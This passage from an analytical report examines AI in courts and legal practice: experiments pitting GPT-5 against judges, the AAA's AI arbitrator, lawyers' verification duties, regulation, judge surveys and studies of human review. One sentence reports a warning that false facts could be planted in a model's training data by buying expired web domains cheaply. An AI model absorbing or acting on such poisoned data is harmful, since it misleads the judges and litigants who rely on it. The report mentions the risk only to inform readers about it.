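Neither experiment included a rule that clearly misfires, such as a ban on vehicles in a park that would keep out a war memorial. A limit on damages is controversial, but a legislature may adopt one deliberately. The Wyoming versions were also plain cases once the judge had found the rule and the place of the accident in the file. GPT-5's perfect score there is good evidence that it can apply a clear rule despite a long file and irrelevant details, but little evidence of how it would handle atypical disputes.

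GPT-5's perfect score is less reassuring in the South Dakota versions, which are closer to a hard case. It chose the law of the shared home state 100 times out of 100, although Posner and Saran consider the question open. The judges' disagreement at least showed that the question was arguable, which a litigant who saw only GPT-5's decisions would have had no reason to suspect. On Hart's view, those decisions concealed a choice. GPT-5 may have found the right answer on Dworkin's view, but agreement with the experiment's designers cannot prove that.

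Researchers can avoid the problem when later events show the right answer. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges did, and using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Few disputes have a single measurable target like this, and no later event will show what it means to "select" a trailer.

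A better experiment on judging would mix plain cases with cases in which following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. A panel of lawyers would sort the cases into these two groups beforehand, and models and judges would then decide all of them. A good judge should rarely depart from the wording in the plain cases but should do so in the others. A strict formalist would fail on the cases that call for a departure, while a judge swayed by sympathy would probably fail on some of the plain ones.

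### Posner's three obstacles

In a lecture in April 2026, Posner named three obstacles to replacing judges with AI, which appear in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

A model cannot reliably explain its own decision, because the plausible reasons it writes may not be what produced the result. Judges have the same weakness, since none of those in the war-crimes experiment mentioned the influence of sympathy. Appeal courts already deal with this by reviewing a judge's stated reasons rather than private motives, and they could review a model's reasons the same way.

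The second obstacle is that judges belong to an institution. They answer to higher courts, deal with courts elsewhere and respond to political and social pressure. In their war-crimes paper, Posner and Saran add that judges have different philosophies, which a single model may not reproduce. In the accident paper, they doubt that voters would accept a machine they could not influence through appointments. This obstacle is a stronger objection to replacing all judges than to using AI below them, because a human court could still hear appeals from the AI's decisions.

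Posner calls the third the "paradox of the official story". Models learn law largely from published opinions, which give a judge's public justification and leave out other influences. A model that decided cases as judges really do, and explained its decisions as they do, would have to hide its actual reasons. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting this. A formalist might answer that the official story is the right standard, and that a machine should follow it even if human judges don't.

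Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI in the background. But for a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Asking a model what words mean

Some judges already use language models for the narrower task of finding a word's ordinary meaning. Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on a federal appeals court, did so in *Snell*, a case about whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he found the answer helpful, although the point did not decide the case. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, uses this opinion and his later one in *Deleon* to argue that the design of a chatbot's interface affects how critically a judge reads its answers.

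The idea makes some sense, because a model trained on a lot of ordinary writing may have learned how people use a word. Posner and Saran mention an experiment in which Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects were vehicles under a rule like Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. Its answers matched people's reasonably well. But a judge who knows that most people call something a vehicle still has to decide whether the rule should ban it.

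Other researchers have found that models' answers are unstable. According to the literature review in Posner and Saran, Choi found that models are highly sensitive to how a question is phrased and often disagree with one another. Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes in wording often produced markedly different answers to legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models who should win invented disputes and sometimes got a different winner when they repeated exactly the same question. For some models this happened with up to half of the disputes, even with the randomness setting at zero.

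Posner and Saran, by contrast, reworded the instructions in the accident experiment, and GPT-5 still chose the expected law every time. Newer models may be more stable, or wording may matter most when a question is close. If wording does matter most then, a judge who asks only once may get a confident answer and never learn that the question was close. It would be better to ask several models, in several wordings that each side has seen, and publish all the answers. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would prove less because models often make the same mistake, as they did on Colombian law.

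A model's answers may also reflect the interests of people who influenced its training. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects that private interests shape these systems. Harvard Law School reports a panellist's warning, based on research at Google, that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60. The risk is probably greater for rare terms, because fewer genuine documents use them.

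### Predicting a missing contract term

Critics of these methods also object that nobody can check a model's interpretation, because there is no agreed right answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created one for contracts by hiding a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated. They described an event that would have made the term matter, then asked people and language models to predict the hidden term. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%.

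The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. The models still did better than every human group on the unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and one-third from the specific language of the contract.

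This is impressive evidence that models can infer what parties probably wanted. But in atypical contracts, a court that adopted the prediction would impose the wrong term about four times in ten. In addition, the parties had agreed on every term hidden in the experiment. A real gap may exist because the parties never thought about the event or could not agree, and then there may be no shared intention to infer.

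Arbel and Hoffman would let courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that either side can challenge, and let parties name a model in the contract. John Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, argues that choosing a model means choosing among philosophies of contract. He recommends disclosing the model and the prompts, and checking important advice with several systems.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

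Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute, already uses AI to draft decisions. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 arbitrators' decisions in construction cases.

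The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They confirm that the system has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The system analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents.
4. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, revises it if needed and issues the final award.

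The second step is a sensible safeguard because a party can correct a misunderstood fact before it affects the result. But the parties do not see the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed. Michigan's fraud findings showed that involving a person does not guarantee careful review. The AAA could help outsiders judge its review by publishing how often arbitrators change a draft's outcome.

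Both parties must choose the AI arbitrator. If either refuses, or the dispute is outside its scope, they can use a human arbitrator instead. When asked whether the system suits complex or subjective cases, the AAA answers "Not yet." It excludes disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. That would rule out the altered trailer dispute even if the AAA extended the service to leases, because somebody would have to testify about who chose the trailers.

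These limits screen out difficult evidence more reliably than difficult law. Two companies may agree on every document and still disagree about a clause that no court has interpreted. The AAA doesn't explain in its answers whether such a case would leave the AI process or stay in it and rely on the human arbitrator to notice the difficulty.

The AAA reports that early testing made cases 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a more ambitious AAA projection that awards will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40% to 50%. There seem to be no published results from 2026 on how many parties have used the system, how often arbitrators revised its drafts or whether the losing parties thought the process was fair.

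### When a decision makes law for other people

The American Arbitration Association plans to keep the system's drafts in line with human experts' judgement, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. That is a reasonable way to check routine construction awards, but it works less well for a court facing a new question, because the court's answer also affects people outside the case.

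If a Virginia appeals court ruled that a finance company "selects" trailers when its staff recommend a model, other finance companies might rewrite their leases, charge more or forbid their staff to give advice. Whether the ruling is good depends partly on these effects and on how well its reasons fit the rest of the law. A test based on past decisions cannot measure how good the ruling is, because no past court has answered the question.

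Such a test can also penalise a model for an answer that courts later adopt. In 2018, a model that called the Kansas limit on damages unconstitutional would have lost marks for contradicting existing decisions, but a year later the same answer would have been correct. Someone who agrees with Dworkin can say it was correct all along, but a benchmark built in 2018 would not have shown that.

Experienced judges could still evaluate a model's rulings by comparing its reasons with a human judge's, without knowing which was which, and considering how each ruling would affect later cases. This would not settle who should have the power to make the choice. A company that replaced one model with another might change how the law develops without any legislature or higher court deciding that it should.

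Supporters of AI arbitration can reply that private awards set no precedent. An award binds only the parties, who agreed to the process, so it may be enough to judge AI arbitration by its speed, its cost and how well its decisions match those of experienced arbitrators. This is a good answer for the AAA's current cases, in which both sides choose the system and a person issues the award.

It becomes weaker if private systems replace courts for whole classes of disputes. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) predict that their own product, Arbitrus, will do this. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling the system, so these figures need independent support. But if the prediction came true, courts would hear fewer of the cases that let them settle open questions.

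A widely used system could also create rules in practice without setting precedents. If it interpreted "select" the same way in thousands of leases, finance companies would learn that interpretation from their own awards and draft their contracts around it. A haulier with one dispute would have no such record, and no published decision to challenge.

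## Dividing the work between lawyer and machine

In the AAA's system a human arbitrator issues every award, Garfield's solicitors are responsible for every letter it sends, and Judge Rosenstengel wants lawyers to argue without a chatbot. People give three reasons for such rules. The first is skill, because the person does the task better than the system or catches its mistakes. The second is responsibility, because there must be someone a court can fine or a client can sue. The third is entitlement, because parties have a right to a human decision even if a machine would decide equally well.

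Skill is the least durable of the three. Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. A later trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the same model made students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved their analysis only slightly and unevenly. Newer models have since produced large gains in quality. The comparison also depends on which person does the work. Ho and Martin report that in the Stanford study of contract-law answers, professors marked one colleague's answers as harmful nearly 40% of the time, far more often than the AI's.

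Someone must still be responsible for the work even if the model improves, but a legislature could shift that responsibility to the company that sells the system, for example by making it liable and requiring it to carry insurance. Naming a responsible person achieves little if that person has no time to check the work. A solicitor who approves 500 letters in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, and so takes the blame without much control over the content.

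Whether a machine should be allowed to decide cases depends on what people value in a court. Linna and Linna list impartiality, predictability and reasons that the parties and the public can scrutinise. A machine might one day provide all of these. Someone who still insists on a human judge must care about something else, such as being able to persuade the person who decides, or being judged by someone who lives under the same law. Parties already give up a public judge when they agree to arbitration, and attitudes to machines may change too.

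### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or the party if there is no lawyer, to sign every court filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that it has no improper purpose and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. Its legal arguments must rest on existing law or on a "nonfrivolous argument" for changing the law or making new law. The haulier's lawyer may therefore file an untested reading of "select" that an AI suggested, but only after looking into it. An opponent who asks for sanctions must normally give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, though a judge acting without such a request need not.

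The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing professional duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state makes its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect client information, and bill only for the hours they work. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not have to reread every contract. But a lawyer must not leave giving legal advice or negotiating a client's claim to AI alone.

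England's main authority is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies when someone else used the AI. In *Al-Haroun*, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI research without checking it. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court also expects heads of chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understands these duties. The court did not begin contempt proceedings against the lawyers in either case.

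English rules may soon require witnesses and experts to declare any AI used to prepare their statements and reports. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended this in October 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempted transcription, spell checking and similar help. The focus on witnesses makes sense because a witness's statement is valuable only if it is the witness's own recollection, whereas a lawyer's argument is no worse for having come from a machine.

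India's Supreme Court has drafted a broader rule, which would require disclosure whenever AI helped with a pleading. An association of the court's advocates objects that disclosure could prejudice the judge against the client, and proposes a certificate that the lawyer has personally verified every authority. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas points out that even a certificate would not catch a lawyer who overstates what a real case decided. A certificate is still more useful than disclosure, since a judge who learns only that a lawyer used AI does not know whether the lawyer checked the result.

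### Rules for courts, and what judges do

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Similar systems for arbitration and other private dispute resolution also count, but a lawyer's own research tool does not, and neither do purely administrative uses such as removing names from judgments. The provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, keep records and design it so that a person can oversee it and override its output. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

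These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The clearest statement that judges must make the final decision is in the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves. The binding articles require effective oversight, which is closer to a rule about skill and responsibility than to a right to a human judge.

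American federal courts have only temporary guidance on AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that the guidance consists of general suggestions, which allow experiments with AI but caution against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Judge Edith Jones of a federal appeals court went further, writing that the public must not even perceive that judges outsource their judgment. Her concern would remain even if the AI were always right. California lets each of its courts ban generative AI in chambers. Ho and Martin argue that a ban leaves judges less able to evaluate what litigants do with AI, and would rather give judges a secure system for testing several models.

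Federal judges vary in how much they use AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues wrote in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in four types of court, and 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, and judges preferred tools built into legal databases to general chatbots.

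Among judges, 33% permitted their staff to use AI, 18% discouraged it without a formal ban, 20% prohibited it and 24% had no official policy. Only 7% of bankruptcy judges prohibited it, compared with about 26% of trial judges and 27% of magistrate judges, who handle preliminary matters and some trials. These labels are imprecise. One judge who "prohibited" AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, while one who permitted it wrote that "we specifically do not allow AI to reason or write for us".

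The answers also show some confusion about what counts as using AI. About 38% of judges said they had never used any of the listed tools at work, but in answer to another question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work. Some may have tried a tool only once or not think of an AI search in Westlaw as AI. Jaitley and colleagues found that judges chose "make decisions" as a use of AI more often for themselves than for their staff, so at least one judge must have reported using it that way.

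With 112 responses, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeal judges responded, so the survey provides little evidence about the courts that settle most open questions of law. Training is also scarce, since 61% of judges said their court administration had offered none or they were unsure whether it had.

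### Whether a chatbot can practise law without a licence

American states generally forbid anyone but a licensed lawyer to practise law for other people. A book may explain lease law to the general public, but applying that law to one person's lease looks much more like legal advice. A chatbot applies the law to a particular case when it tells a user what to do about a dispute they have described.

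People may represent themselves, so the issue is whether that freedom extends to the company whose chatbot helps them. Kalish argues that an unlicensed human friend who advised Dela Torre as ChatGPT allegedly did would plainly have broken the law. An Illinois statute from the mid-1800s restricts unlicensed people, and another from 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services. Nippon Life sued OpenAI under the older statute, although Kalish considers the 1917 statute a more obvious fit. The court may therefore decide the case without resolving how the 1917 statute applies to chatbots.

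These laws are newer and less universal than they may seem. An 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. Illinois's Supreme Court justified its restriction in 1841 as protection against the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". That argument is about skill, so it weakens as chatbots improve. But licensing also gives clients a person who owes them a duty of confidentiality and whom a regulator can discipline, which a more accurate chatbot does not provide.

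Lawmakers can divide the work differently. Texas excludes software from its definition of the practice of law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This protects the seller, but users cannot tell from a warning on every answer which of their disputes are atypical. England and Wales reserve only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking in court, for authorised people. Anyone may give legal advice there, so a chatbot may advise a debtor, but a firm needs authorisation to conduct claims for clients.

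### Whether human review works

Most rules on legal AI assume that a lawyer and a machine together do better than either alone. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with law students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or with no AI. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the tasks.

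Work quality improved in four of the six tasks, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve Work Quality and Efficiency* (2025). The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

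The work submitted by the 127 students contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. If every student completed all six tasks, and a third of the tasks fell under each condition, there were about 254 submissions per tool, and at most about 4% of those written with o1-preview contained a hallucination. These counts exclude any hallucinations the students caught before submitting, so they don't measure how well the students checked their work.

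Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran a more revealing trial in 2026 with about 100 students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes its four stages, all on an obscure area of property law:

1. Students had 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo on the law. Half used Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Everyone took a ten-minute test of understanding, without AI or the sources.
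3. Everyone had an hour to apply the law to new facts, without AI but with their own first memo.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

AI improved the students' first memos by 50% to 70%. The two groups then did about equally well on a test taken without notes, with averages of 3.86 and 3.88 out of six, but the students who had started with AI wrote better second memos. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* suggests that early use of AI strengthened their independent reasoning. A simpler explanation is that they were working from better notes. That would explain why they did no better on the test, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that their advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo. The result is still useful because practising lawyers also have their notes.

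In the last stage, weak memos generally improved, and the lowest scorers gained nearly two points. Some strong memos got worse, and the best lost as many as eight. Good students may have accepted smoother but shallower text from the AI. But no group revised without AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the change AI caused. Unusually high and low marks are partly luck and tend to move toward the average the next time. The students were also tired and short of time, conditions in which Bednar and colleagues sensibly advise lawyers not to turn to AI.

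An experiment by Shaw and Nave measured over-reliance more directly, though with reasoning puzzles instead of legal work. Nearly 1,400 people could consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to GIPA's *The evidence underneath*, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, an AI that was right a fraction *p* of the time would help on average when:

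25*p* > 15(1 − *p*), so *p* > 37.5%

Most legal AI systems pass that test easily on routine questions but may fail it on an atypical dispute. The user often cannot tell whether a dispute is routine or atypical.

Errors also get past professionals. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. In India, an insolvency tribunal relied on six authorities, three of which did not exist. The bank's lawyers had never cited those three, so they came from the tribunal's own research. They survived a first appeal, but the Supreme Court set the decision aside in July 2026, Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports.

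A reviewer can also make good work worse. Suppose a system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and its reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong answers but spoils a fraction *b* of the right ones. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

A reviewer who corrects half of the errors (*c*) and spoils 3% of the right answers (*b*) reduces a 60% error rate to about 31%. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 4%. Review helps only when the system's error rate, *e*, is above *b*/(*b* + *c*), which is about 5.7% here. These rates are invented, and none of the trials above measured *b* and *c* for practising lawyers. But they show how the argument from skill can fail for routine claims and still be strong for atypical ones.

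The kind of review also matters. Checking that a cited case exists almost never spoils a correct citation, so it is worth doing even when errors are rare. Rewriting a sound argument is riskier because it can make the argument worse. Software can also direct the reviewer to the original text. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues report an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% without lowering quality. Students who follow highlights still read the complaint itself, which they might not do if they relied on a summary.

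### Who should do what

The table below is this report's own judgement, based on the systems available in late 2026. It is not a statement of the law, and it assumes that the client has a lawyer.

| Task | The system may do alone | A person must check | A person must decide | Hand the case over when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sort claims, and sort them again after each new filing | A sample of the claims it called routine | Which kinds of claim the service accepts | A fact fits no category, or the defendant brings a counterclaim |
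| Interview | Collect the story, dates and documents | Key facts, against the original papers | Whether enough is known to act | The client's account and the papers disagree |
| Research | Search, and record what it searched for | Every authority relied on, and the version in force | Whether an open question is worth pursuing | Authorities conflict, or none addresses the point |
| Argument | Draft arguments for both sides | Whether each comparison with a precedent is fair | What to argue and what to concede | The case depends on a reading no court has adopted |
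| Checking | Look up citations and compare quotations | Holdings, opposing authority and omissions | Whether to sign and file | A source cannot be found, or an important issue is missing |
| Hearing | Predict questions and prepare notes beforehand | The notes, against the record | What to tell the judge | A question rests on a disputed fact or an unfamiliar holding |
| Settlement | Calculate the value of an offer from stated odds | The odds, and the evidence behind the other side's claims | Whether to accept, which is the client's choice | The other side relies on a document it will not show |
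| Decision | Summarise the submissions and draft an award, if both parties agree | The draft, against the evidence and the law | The result and the reasons | A witness's honesty matters, or the ruling would settle an open question |

Most entries in the third column depend on skill, so the column should shrink as systems improve. A firm could drop a check once its measurements show that the check no longer catches more errors than it introduces, much as Opinion 512 lets a lawyer stop rereading every contract. The firm should measure this separately for atypical disputes and keep checking those longer.

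The fourth column will change more slowly. A lawyer decides whether to file because Rule 11 holds the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. The client decides whether to settle because the claim belongs to the client, and neither a lawyer nor a machine has the right to give it away. If a system became better than any judge at deciding document-only disputes, the entry for decisions would rest entirely on responsibility and entitlement. Legislatures and the parties would then have to decide how much those matter to them.

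The warning signs in the last column matter most for a service with little human supervision. Software can detect several of them, such as a counterclaim or a missing source, without judging how hard the dispute is. It may miss others, such as an unfair comparison with a precedent or an issue nobody thought of, so a person still has to look at some cases that seem routine.

### When the alternative is no lawyer

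Many people cannot afford the service that the table describes. Their best option depends on the size and difficulty of the claim, as an invented example shows. Suppose a claimant has a 20% chance of recovering the money without help. Hiring a lawyer raises the chance to 60% but costs £2,500, which the other side will not reimburse. With a nearly free AI system, the chance is 45% if the claim is routine and 25% if it is atypical. For £300, a lawyer could spend an hour or two checking the system's work on the atypical claim, raising the chance to 40%.

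| Help with a £5,000 claim | Routine | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| AI system | £2,250 | £1,250 |
| AI system and a short check | – | £1,700 |
| Lawyer throughout | £500 | £500 |

The figures are average recoveries after fees. A lawyer gives the best chance of winning, but the fee is half the claim, so the average result is the worst. Hiring a lawyer instead of using the system pays only if a routine claim is worth more than £2,500/0.15, or about £16,700, or an atypical claim more than £2,500/0.35, or about £7,100. The short check pays for itself on any atypical claim above £2,000.

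A rule that required a lawyer to handle every atypical dispute from start to finish would therefore leave many claimants worse off. Letting lawyers sell a short check of the system's work would help more of them, especially if the system could flag any uncertain fact or authority. The calculation leaves out losses beyond the claim itself, such as paying the other side's costs. The argument for using a lawyer is much stronger in an eviction or custody dispute, where a mistake may cost someone a home or time with a child.

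When AI makes filings easy to produce, it can also create work and problems for other people. In October 2026 Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, suggested a strict page limit for people without lawyers because judges were struggling with claims drafted by AI (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). A page limit is better than a ban because it saves the judge's time and still lets the litigant use AI. But an unusual dispute may need more explanation than a routine one, so the judge should be able to allow extra pages. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report's warning that litigants' AI tools could undermine efforts to calm family disputes. A stronger letter written with such a tool may damage a parent's relationship with the other parent.

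Nobody yet knows whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that the justice system measures whether AI saves time, but not whether it helps people resolve their legal problems. Courts could begin by recording whether people without lawyers used AI, what kind of dispute they had and how it ended. They would need to compare AI users with similar litigants who had no help, because almost any affordable service would look bad if its users were compared with clients of good lawyers.
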